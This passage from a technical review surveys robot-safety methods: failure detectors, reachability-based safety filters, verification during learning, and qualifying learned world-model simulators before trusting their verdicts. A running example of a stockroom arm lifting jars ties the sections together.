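| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's lead is largest on the BEHAVIOR-1K household tasks, which are also the longest. The 0.78 score comes from a threshold that allows false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs. If the false-alarm rate was the full 20%, the detector caught about 76% of the failures. On real robot arms running four different policies, Foresight's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

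For a robot that keeps learning, the most important test of a failure detector is whether it still works after the policy changes. A detector trained on runs of $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that sometimes recovers from a missed grasp, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on another policy, ACT. A detector trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on $\pi_{0.5}$. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that a detector with no recoveries in its training data may classify them as failures. If an update teaches the stockroom arm to regrasp a slipping jar, the old monitor might stop the arm while it is regrasping. Engineers therefore have to retest the monitor whenever they replace the policy.

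Foresight takes 183 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor. That is too slow to check every action, but Foresight runs only once per chunk of actions, and a chunk lasts 16 steps in one of the tested set-ups.

### How early the alarm comes

A detector can classify every run correctly and still raise the alarm too late to prevent a failure. Foresight's accuracy scores don't depend on when the alarm comes, and the accuracy tests give no warning time in seconds.

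*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors that read a policy's internal signals, and shows that they can identify failed runs accurately but still raise alarms late. On one set of simulated tasks, every monitor separated failed runs from successful ones perfectly. Yet on that set and another, only 29 to 38% of the alarms from the quicker of two monitors came before the failure began. Some of those early alarms may have been false alarms that happened to come before a real failure.

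In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured warning time directly. They recorded 2,852 runs of 18 tasks, such as inserting and wiping, and had people mark the frames in which something was going wrong. Their world model predicts both contact forces and images over the next 50 steps of planned motion, and a small network uses these predictions to estimate whether something is about to go wrong. The stockroom would need force predictions like these to enforce its 12-newton limit.

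The median warning time was 28.0 steps (0.93 seconds) on tasks from the main training set and 25.1 steps (0.84 seconds) on new tasks. An arm moving at half a metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in a quarter of a second, well within the median warning time. Balanced accuracy was 0.765 on the training tasks and 0.710 on the new ones, so the monitor still makes many mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues used the predictions to choose between possible actions, task success rose from 52.6% to 61.5% without retraining the policy.

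Early warning may not require a world model. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the policy's planned actions. It measures how much consecutive plans differ and how large the planned movements are, and it raised alarms before failures became visible. This takes much less computation than running a video model. However, a policy that hasn't detected a slipping jar may still produce steady plans. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also uses the camera images, and it both recognizes failures already under way and predicts where the proposed action will lead.

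### Finding the point of no return

After an alarm, the robot still has to choose what to do next. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model to work out whether the robot can still avoid failure and which action gives it the best chance of doing so.

Their method, the latent safety filter, comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes filters of this family that keep a four-legged robot upright while people pull hard on it. The traditional method requires equations for how the system moves and what counts as a failure. Engineers can write these for a collision, but they can hardly do so for sweets spilling out of a bag, so Nakamura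 and colleagues learn both the motion and the failure condition from data.

The method begins with a margin function $l(z)$, which should be positive when the latent state $z$ is safe and negative when it is a failure. People label camera images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to predict the labels from the latent states.

Now suppose that the robot follows some rescue plan $\pi$ from state $z$, passing through states $z_0 = z, z_1, z_2$ and so on. One failure is enough to ruin the plan, so the plan is only as good as its lowest margin. The value $V(z)$ is the lowest margin under the best possible plan:

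$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{s\ge 0}\ l(z_s)$$

If $V(z)$ is negative, every plan leads to a failure.

Nobody can try every plan, but the problem splits into the present and the future. The lowest margin occurs either now or later. The robot can't change its present margin, so its choice of action affects only what comes later. If an action leads to state $z'$, the best it can do from there is $V(z')$. Therefore

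$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\ \max_{a} V(z') \Big\}$$

where the world model predicts $z'$ for each action $a$. (If the model's predictions are random, the formula uses the average of $V(z')$.)

Before each step, the filter predicts the state $z'$ that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If its value $V(z')$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the rescue policy takes over and picks the action with the highest $V(z')$.

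### A four-state example

Suppose that the stockroom arm has its new, slippery pads, and that a jar can be in one of four states. It is secure, creeping slowly down between the pads, sliding fast, or dropped. The arm has two actions, to keep lifting or to set the jar back down in the crate. The margins are invented:

| State | Margin $l$ | After lifting | After setting down | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
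| Secure | 3 | Creeping | Secure | 3 |
| Creeping | 2 | Sliding | Secure | 2 |
| Sliding | 1 | Dropped | Dropped | −1 |
| Dropped | −1 | Dropped | Dropped | −1 |

We find the values by starting with $V = l$ for every state and applying the rule until nothing changes. For a sliding jar, both actions lead to a drop, so $V = \min\{1, \max(-1,-1)\} = -1$. For a creeping jar, lifting leads to −1 but setting down leads to 3, so $V = \min\{2, \max(-1, 3)\} = 2$. For a secure jar, $V = \min\{3, \max(2, 3)\} = 3$. Another round gives the same numbers.

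The sliding jar has a positive margin because it is still between the pads, but its value is negative because neither action can save it. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that checked only the margin would let the arm lift a creeping jar, since the next state has a margin of 1, and the jar would be lost. A filter that checks the value blocks the lift and has the arm set the jar down.

The policy will then try to lift the jar again, the jar will creep again, and the filter will set it down again. No jar breaks, but none reaches the shelf. The filter can prevent harm while the engineers fix the policy, but it can't do the policy's task.

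A real latent state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to store $V$ in a table. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate $V$, using reinforcement learning (trial and error) on rollouts inside the world model. They also discount the future slightly so that the rule has a single solution.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter used images and the car's heading. The paper's first version reports that it misclassified 2.7% of states, and only 0.5% were states where a collision was unavoidable but the filter classified them as safe. From 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the filter kept it safe in 240. A filter that had the car's exact position kept it safe in 244.

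In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded accident, the value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the margin function detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10, and the arm lifted the green block in the other 40. A competing safety method allowed 11 topples at its strictest setting, but failed to finish the task in 35 of the 50 trials.

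In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Its policy was trained only on a closed bag, so its training contained no spills. Without the filter, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 3% of the time.

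The filter also worked when a person steered the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the bottom of the bag, slowed a side-to-side movement, and didn't interfere when the person held the bag safely by its open end. It ran at 15 hertz, fast enough to check every action.

### What the methods presuppose

Like the stockroom's simulator, the filter's world model needs examples of accidents in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations of spilling sweets, and the lead author labelled the runs in about two and a half hours. Researchers can spill sweets on purpose, but they can't injure people to record 150 examples of crushed hands. Staged accidents with dummies or props might fill part of the gap.

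Ordinary operation produces fewer useful failures than one might expect, because careful operators stop a robot when it starts to go wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures*, only 9 to 14% of the frames in failed real attempts came after the failure began, compared with 64 to 66% in simulation. The monitors' ROC-AUC was just 0.70 and 0.60 on the two real-robot tasks. Ward's approach needs no failures for training, but it can't tell dangerous situations from merely unusual ones.

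The robot also needs a rescue action that works. Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop, which suits an arm over a crate but would make a quadcopter fall. The basic latent filter takes over at the last moment with its strongest correction, and the sudden jerk could shake a jar loose. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes later filters that adjust the policy's action gently as danger approaches.

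The filter also relies on the world model to determine which rescues are possible. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's model without any right turns, the filter classified states as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car. That error makes the filter more cautious, but a model that predicts a rescue the real robot can't perform would make the filter wait too long to intervene.

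The filter's reliability therefore depends on the world model, starting with its encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, and the filter then treats them alike. The model's physics can also become outdated. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter can at best try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", so it would allow the lift until the engineers updated the model for the new pads.

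A prediction-error monitor running beside the filter could catch this mistake, but only after the jar had begun to slide. Some newer filters, such as the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), adapt to errors in the world model. Engineers can also use the logged alarms to retrain the policy, though the monitor then influences the policy it is supposed to check.

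## The case for verifying while the robot learns

A proof can cover every lift within a stated range at once, whereas a simulated test covers only the lifts the engineers ran, and a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can't detect a slip until the jar starts sliding. Suppose the stockroom arm squeezes with 11 newtons, which is within the 12-newton limit, and accelerates upwards at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. By the friction formula, it holds any jar of up to 0.6 kilograms for every friction coefficient from 0.3 up. The formula also shows that below a coefficient of about 0.26, no squeeze satisfies both safety properties at that acceleration. The engineers would then need pads with more grip, because retraining couldn't help.

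A proof, like a test result, applies only to the policy that was checked. Engineers usually train a policy first and verify it afterwards, so they have to verify it again each time they retrain it. If verification takes longer than the gap between updates, the proof will be about a policy the robot no longer runs. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers this approach unsatisfactory in principle and brittle in practice when environments and goals keep changing. He wants the verifier to run alongside the learning algorithm and check each change to the policy as it happens.

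His paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of a 2026 conference on autonomous agents.

### Delgrange's warehouse robot

Delgrange illustrates the agenda with a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse. Its specification requires it to eventually deliver the package while always avoiding collisions with workers and other robots.

The first step is to turn that sentence into a reward, the score that the policy learns to maximise. Engineers usually write rewards by hand, and a careless one (10 points for a delivery, minus 5 for a collision) can still give the robot a positive score for a delivery in which it hits someone. Delgrange proposes writing the specification in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and having a program derive the reward from it. Learning from unrestricted temporal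 logic is intractable in general, so he suggests a discounted version, in which later events count for less. This makes learning feasible, but it gives a collision far in the future less weight than one now.

As the robot learns, a verifier repeatedly checks by what margin the policy satisfies the specification in the current world model. If forklift traffic changes and that margin falls below a threshold, the verifier can reject risky updates and send the robot to collect data where the model is weak.

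The verifier can't process raw camera images, so it works with a compact model in which one state stands for many real situations. Abstraction error measures how far the transitions and rewards in this compact model depart from the real ones. The average error can be small even when the error is large somewhere important. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut with a higher predicted reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. If the shortcut accounts for one in a thousand training steps, the model could be wrong about it every time and still be right 99.9% of the time.

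Delgrange therefore wants the system to estimate the error separately for each part of the warehouse and keep the estimates current. The robot could plan further ahead where the error is small, and the verifier would mark the route as uncertified where the error is large or unknown. He concedes that current estimators are conservative and often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment, neither of which is available to a robot that keeps learning.

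The last part of the agenda deals with surprises such as a blocked corridor. A language model would revise the specification and describe the new situation in a small program written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. Storm, a tool that checks such models, would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to correct the program. The robot would then use the corrected program as a temporary world model to plan a way around the problem.

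Storm can verify that the program satisfies the specification, but not that the program describes the corridor correctly. It also seems unwise to let a language model rewrite the whole specification, but engineers could let it change the delivery route while keeping the rule against collisions fixed. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as the specification drifts.

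### Updates that are no worse under any plausible model

For verification during learning, Delgrange proposes to build on safe policy improvement. This method keeps a set $\mathcal{C}$ of all the world models consistent with the data so far. It accepts a new policy $\pi'$ in place of the old policy $\pi$ only if

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal{C}}\big[J_M(\pi')-J_M(\pi)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected performance of policy $\pi$ in model $M$. In words, the update must be no worse than the old policy under every model in the set.

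Suppose the old delivery policy uses the corridor and the new one uses the shortcut. The robot's few visits to the shortcut are consistent with three models of its traffic. The figures are invented and give the share of deliveries completed without a collision:

| Candidate model | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut nearly empty | 90% | 99% | +9 points |
| Light forklift traffic | 90% | 96% | +6 points |
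| Heavy forklift traffic | 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The new policy's success rate averages 93% across the three models, so an engineer who went by the average would install it. But the update fails the safe policy improvement test because it would perform worse than the current policy in heavy traffic. If a week of observing the shortcut rules out heavy traffic, only the first two models remain and the same update passes.

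The rule can reject part of an update and keep the rest. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) developed a method that improves on the old policy where the model is accurate and keeps the old policy elsewhere. They showed that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, and offered an approximate algorithm. According to Delgrange, methods of this kind work with fixed data sets and sets of states small enough to list, but they need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

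"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. If the old policy drops one jar in fifty, an update that also drops one in fifty passes. If $J$ combines speed and breakages in one score, an update that drops more jars could still pass by working faster. Like Robo-COP's gate, this rule would need separate scores for safety properties, each with an absolute limit as well.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks that learn from images. It illustrates how the shortcut problem arises with a world model that assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true reward is negative. Because the old policy almost never entered that region, the error barely affects the model's training score, yet the best policy according to the model goes straight there.

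Their remedy is to keep each new policy close to the old one. For every situation $s$ and action $a$, the ratio of new to old probability must stay within limits:

$$2-C\ \le\ \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\ \le\ C,\qquad 1<C<2$$

With $C = 1.2$, one update can raise the rate at which a policy takes the shortcut from 1% to at most 1.2%. Reaching 50% would take at least 22 updates, during which the robot would collect data about the shortcut. Small steps limit the damage from a bad update, but the robot could still collide with something on one of the extra trips through the shortcut.

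Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finite sets of states and actions, policies updated within these limits keep improving and converge to the best one. Their practical algorithm matched or outperformed strong alternatives on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, but it has not controlled a robot. Delgrange also notes in the agenda that this line of work still lacks a practical algorithm that uses the world model itself to choose actions.

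### When a world model is accurate enough for a decision

Checking an update against every plausible model can be expensive. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use a simpler test. They compare the advantage that the world model predicts for a change with the amount by which the model could be wrong about that particular comparison:

$$T = S - B - \xi$$

Here $S$ is the predicted advantage, $B$ is a bound on the world model's error, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of simulated runs. The system adopts the change only if $T$ is positive. If the model predicts a gain of 6 points, with $B = 4$ and $\xi = 1$, the change passes by 1 point. A predicted gain of 3 points fails, but the change may not be harmful. The system keeps the old behaviour while it collects more evidence.

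The bound has to concern the particular decision because overall accuracy is a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions, while the largest possible error can be harmless. Suppose that grip A secures a jar 50.0% of the time and grip B 49.9%. If the world model predicts the correct rate for A but 50.1% for B, its error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make a robot that relies on it pick the worse grip.

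Now suppose the model always predicts that a lamp on the wall is on when it is off, so its predicted next state never matches the real one. If the lamp has no effect on the jars, the model still gives the exact success rate of every policy.

Choosing grip B lowers the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters if the aim is to improve average performance. But if a rule allows one dropped jar per thousand lifts, that difference would equal the entire limit.

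Zhu and colleagues also prove that logs of ordinary operation, such as the stockroom's, may not be enough, however long they are, to determine whether a poor result came from the world model or from how the robot used it. The missing information can concern an action the robot never tried, and getting it then requires trying that action.

In tests on small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, the method cut the rate of harmful decisions from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 proposed decisions. It also raised success rates for language models that call software tools, but the tests did not include robots. The strict guarantees for repeated use require a finite set of states, fresh samples of every action in every state, and a task that stays the same.

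The number of samples needed to certify an improvement scales with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large takes about four times as many samples. This is a problem for continuous learning, which tends to produce many small improvements. However, the same samples can support many decisions. In one experiment, 664 real samples were enough for 200 decisions that would have taken 350,400 samples if checked separately.

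### Verifying a controller that sees through a camera

Engineers can already prove some things about controllers that work from a few numbers, such as position and speed. Such proofs are much harder when the controller uses a camera, because no equation gives the exact image for each position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that produces one image for each physical state. Engineers still supply the equations of motion, so the learned part of this world model only generates the images.

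The network has to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the controller. Geng and colleagues find these by covering patches of each image and measuring how much the controller's action changes, then give errors in the influential areas more weight during training. They also penalise the network when the controller reacts differently to the generated image and the original. An updated controller may react to other parts of the image, so they would probably have to refit the network after each update.

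Verification starts with a box of possible starting states, such as every distance from 6 to 8 metres combined with every speed from 6 to 6.4 metres per second. The verifier calculates limits on all the images these states could produce, then on the actions the controller could take, and then on the states that could follow. It repeats this for 20 steps. If every state the robot could reach satisfies the specification, the whole box passes. If every possible run breaks the specification, the box fails. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and tries again.

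The controllers were small networks that read greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, and all four systems were simulations. The table gives the share of starting states still unknown when the time ran out:

| System | Varying quantities | Time limit | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 400 seconds | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 seconds | 4.31% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 800 seconds | 8.18% |
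| Car braking behind a stopped vehicle | 4 | 800 seconds | 55.55% |

The verifier left 8.18% of the states unknown, but the other 91.82% are not all safe, because they include states that it proved would fail. The proof for the braking car covers two seconds of driving and involves four quantities, two of which the camera cannot see: the strength of the brakes and the car's natural deceleration. Engineers could treat the friction of the stockroom's pads the same way and verify the policy for a range of pads before anyone changes them.

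A network that draws one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) criticise deterministic models for this reason in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their model has extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so the verifier can check a range of conditions. On another simulated braking task, they divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With 32-by-32-pixel colour images, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours on a data-centre processor, and they estimate that settling all of them would take about 3,600 hours. They also had to replace the original controller's vision network with a simpler one.

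A company that retrained this controller every week would need about 21 such processors running nonstop to keep up. A carmaker could afford that, but this problem has only two state variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting the jar's. A grid with 100 divisions along each variable would have $10^{28}$ cells. Splitting only the difficult boxes reduces that number, but not enough to make it manageable.

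Both methods also verify a finished controller, so they still follow the train-then-verify order that Delgrange wants to replace. They provide part of what he proposes, but they are still far too slow to check every update to a robot arm's controller.

### A proof about the model and the robot in the world

The obvious objection is that all these proofs are about a model rather than the real system. Geng and colleagues say that their certificates hold only for the simulated loop, and they leave transfer to a real system for future work. Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee that their world model matches the camera it replaces.

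Even a small mismatch can matter over a long task. Suppose that, at every step, the model's probability for any event is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. An argument that Zhu and colleagues use in their proofs then limits the true probability of violating a safety property within $H$ steps:

$$P_{\text{real}} \le P_{\text{model}} + H\varepsilon$$

At 15 steps a second, a ten-second lift has 150 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a policy that never drops a jar in the model could drop one in up to 15% of real lifts. To guarantee fewer than one drop in a thousand this way, the engineers would need $\varepsilon$ below about seven in a million. The real gap is usually smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

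Delgrange's reply is continuous calibration, in which the robot keeps comparing its model with the world and its guarantees weaken as the measured error grows. That error is estimated from samples, for example with conformal error margins, so the guarantees hold at a stated confidence level. This works well in the main corridor, where the robot gathers data every day. The robot has almost no data from the shortcut to calibrate against. The verifier can keep the robot out of the shortcut, but before it can certify the route, someone has to clear people from the area and record what happens there.

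A sudden change is harder to deal with. When the technician fits the slippery pads, every model consistent with the stockroom's data still describes the old pads, so the set no longer contains a correct model. Like a prediction-error monitor, calibration would catch this only after jars had started to slip. The engineers can prepare by including models that their data doesn't support, such as models with every friction coefficient down to 0.3. The verifier would then reject a grip force of 6 newtons and accept 11, so the arm would squeeze harder than it needs to on most days.

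## The case for qualifying the simulator before trusting its verdicts

A proof about a world model, or a test run inside one, is weak evidence if the model is wrong. Safety engineers have long had a rule that you must show a tool is good enough for the job before you use its output as evidence. A physics simulator can meet this rule before it is used to judge an untrusted policy, because engineers can check its friction law against a real sliding block, measure the error, and report it beside the policy's test result.

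When a learned simulator is used to evaluate a policy, neither has yet been shown to be trustworthy. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call this a trust inversion in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. They work on automated vehicles at the Technical University of Munich, and they want developers to qualify a world model in stages before counting its verdicts towards a safety claim.

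A simulator that rebuilds a recorded scene in 3D is easier to check than one that generates new scenes, because engineers can compare its pictures with the recording. A generative model produces futures that nobody recorded. The Gemini Robotics Team still measured the gap between such a model and reality for a few kinds of change, by rebuilding simulated scenes on real tables, so Oefinger and colleagues go too far when they call the gap immeasurable. But nobody can measure it for every scene and action, so any qualification can cover only a limited range.

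### Actions the training data rarely contain

A world model learns from recordings in which someone other than the policy under test, such as a human driver or a person steering a robot arm, chose the actions. The recordings support its predictions only for the combinations of observation $o$ and action $a$ they contain. If the policy chooses other actions, the model has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

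If $e(o,a)$ is the model's error for one combination, its average error when judging a policy $\pi$ is

$$E_\pi = \sum_{o,a} d_\pi(o,a)\, e(o,a)$$

where $d_\pi(o,a)$ is the share of the time that this policy meets that combination. The errors can stay the same while the average changes a great deal from one policy to another.

Suppose the stockroom arm's operators made it squeeze with 5 to 10 newtons in 98% of the recorded lifts and harder in the other 2%. The world model gets the outcome wrong in 1% of the gentle lifts and 40% of the hard ones. Its average error on recordings like these is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.8%, which looks excellent, but its error is 40% for a candidate policy that always squeezes with 14 newtons.

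More recordings of the same kind would hardly help, because careful operators avoid crushing grips and careful drivers avoid swerving at speed. Data are therefore scarcest for many of the actions a safety test most needs to cover.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues base their remedy on two established principles. The first comes from verification, validation and accreditation, a long-standing procedure in which engineers approve a simulator for a declared use and require only the accuracy that use needs. Here the use is judging a policy, so the simulated world must respond accurately to that policy's actions. The second comes from automotive safety standards, which require developers to declare the conditions their claims cover and to treat leaving those conditions as a hazard.

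They combine these principles in a ladder of five levels. A simulator can reach a level only after meeting the requirements of all the levels below it. The last column applies the ladder to the stockroom, using invented limits.

| Level | What the simulator may claim | Evidence required | In the stockroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Nothing about the policy; the video looks plausible | Scores for visual quality and stability over time | Jars look like jars and don't flicker |
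| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to different futures | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commanded action | Weak and strong squeezes give different videos |
| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts hold within a declared range | The range of the training data, a maximum prediction length, and refusal of anything outside | Jars up to 0.6 kg, squeezes of 5 to 10 newtons, lifts up to 3 seconds |
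| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell a simulator's failure from a policy's | Known signs of failure outside the range, and a method for assigning the cause | A weak grip looks different from a jar that the simulator has lost track of |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the range | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Policies that drop fewer simulated jars also drop fewer real ones |

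Developers often measure L0 with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those numbers for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) videos:

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower score is better. The formula does not include actions, so the score would stay the same even if every video were paired with the wrong command.

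L1 detects that kind of failure, but a simulator can respond to actions and still be wrong. For example, a simulator that wrongly shows jars slipping more when the arm squeezes harder would pass L1, because its videos vary with the squeeze.

L2 is the first level at which a verdict can be valid. Engineers have to check the simulator's reactions against measured physics within its operating envelope, which is the declared range of conditions and prediction lengths. Designers choose the envelope of a conventional system, but a learned simulator's envelope depends on its training data, so developers have to find the boundary statistically. They might use conformal prediction, or train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The stockroom's simulator should return no verdict on a squeeze of 14 newtons, and a release gate that never counts missing evidence as a pass would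 then hold the candidate back.

The simulator can refuse a test only if it receives the relevant information. The stockroom's new gripper pads look the same as the old ones, so a detector that checks only the starting image would find nothing unusual and let the test go ahead. The envelope therefore has to include facts that cameras don't supply, such as the pads' part number, and someone has to update them when a technician changes a part.

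L4 requires only a correlation, which can be high even when the predicted rates have large errors, so a safety property with a numerical limit would need a further check.

### Vista and Epona

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues evaluated two open-weight driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Both generate driving video and let the user command the car's path. The team used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. For each clip, they compared the commanded manoeuvre with the one the generated car performed.

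A separate neural network, the ACT-Estimator, identified the manoeuvre and path from the generated video. The team first checked this network on real clips, where it recovered the car's path with an average error of 0.77 metres and classified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly. The team's scoring also reproduced the published result for Vista, which followed 30.7% of commands. The table gives the results on the 400 clips.

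| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvre performed (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Final position within 3 m of the commanded one | 8% | 28% |
| Longest prediction with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

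Vista's videos are closer to real footage, but Epona's car follows commands more often and stays near the commanded path for twice as long. Their FVD scores differ by only about 5%, though Vista leads by much more on the motion-sensitive variant. On a third score, which measures the realism of the generated paths rather than the images, Epona did slightly better (2.59 against 2.72, where lower is better).

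Neither model follows commands well enough to judge a driving policy. Both did badly when told to start or stop, and many tests of a driving policy depend on whether the car stops. If the policy brakes in time but the simulated car keeps rolling, the simulator will show a crash that the policy would have avoided.

Both models nonetheless pass L1, because the team requires only that they follow commands significantly more often than chance. With 400 clips, a model that followed about 16% of its commands would pass. The rule can show that a model doesn't ignore its input, but a release gate would need a much higher threshold.

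The 1.8-metre limit, half the width of a US traffic lane, is also looser than it looks. Oefinger and colleagues average the error over all the moments up to a given time, and they report that this average grows roughly in a straight line. If the error at time $t$ is $kt$, the average over the first $h$ seconds is

$$\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h kt\,dt = \frac{kh}{2}$$

The error at the end is $kh$, twice the average. When the average reaches 1.8 metres, the simulated car is therefore about 3.6 metres from its commanded position, a full lane width. Some of that distance lies along the road, where it may matter less, but the limit doesn't guarantee that the car is still in its lane. Epona's lead doesn't depend on the limit, however. With a 3-metre limit, Vista lasts 2.8 seconds, and Epona stays within the limit for the whole period measured.

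The team compared the generated path only with the command, not with a real car's motion, so the test measures how closely the models follow commands but not whether the motion is physically accurate. They also scored Vista on videos released with an existing benchmark but generated Epona's videos themselves. Two models are enough to show that better pictures can go with worse control, but not how often this happens. The models also differ in design, training data and size, so the test can't identify the cause.

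### What remains untested in the ladder

Nobody has yet qualified a simulator at the highest level. At L2, the Munich team measured only prediction length, not refusal or physical accuracy, and they did not attempt L3 or L4. They say that no general method exists for finding the training envelope across different kinds of robots, and that L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce. They also leave open whether the five levels together are sufficient and whether their order is right.

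People who favour simulated testing are most likely to object to the order of the steps. The Veo system and *WorldGym* already have the comparison with real robots that L4 requires, but their published tests don't include L2's refusal of unfamiliar inputs. It seems odd to disregard the most direct evidence available because an intermediate step is missing. Oefinger and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that a comparison is evidence only for the conditions in which it was made. Without a declared envelope, engineers can't tell whether next week's policy still falls within those conditions. That reply justifies drawing narrower conclusions from the comparison rather than ignoring it.

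Continuous validation is harder because a level on the ladder applies to a simulator at one moment, and the stockroom's engineers fine-tune theirs whenever its predictions are wrong. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new simulator, and a change that improves its predictions about slippery pads could make others worse. The engineers could rerun the checks for L0 and L1 automatically, but L4 would need new trials on the real arm.

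### One set of assumptions

Qualifying the simulator supports only part of the case for a robot's safety. Safety engineers set out the whole case in an assurance argument, which breaks a claim such as "this arm rarely drops jars" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In the stockroom, the evidence for the claim about drops comes from simulated lifts. These count only if the simulator is accurate for the gripper's pads, and the evidence for that accuracy comes from real trials with the same pads. When the technician fits new pads, those trials no longer apply, so the claims that depend on them lose their support, even though the policy hasn't changed. The engineers can use the argument to find which evidence they have to replace.

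This works only if everyone defines each condition the same way. Zou (2026), an assurance researcher at the University of York, warns in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different view of uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk. Suppose the designers assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, the simulator's data run from 0.5 to 0.8, and the monitor raises an alarm only when a jar slips. Each choice might be defensible by itself, but nobody has tested the arm between 0.4 and 0.5, and nobody will notice the gap until someone compares all three.

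The York group proposes writing the assumptions down once, in a form that a computer can check. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, combining safety constraints, probabilities and causes. Although it is called a world model, it is quite unlike a video generator. Engineers would use it before release to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, and during operation as a basis for monitoring.

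Causes matter because a safety engineer often wants to know the effect of a deliberate change. Suppose operators slow the arm whenever the jars are wet. The logs will then contain more slips during slow lifts, and a model that learned only this pattern might predict that lifting faster is safer. A causal model includes the facts that moisture lowers friction and that faster lifting requires more force, so it correctly predicts that slowing down is safer.

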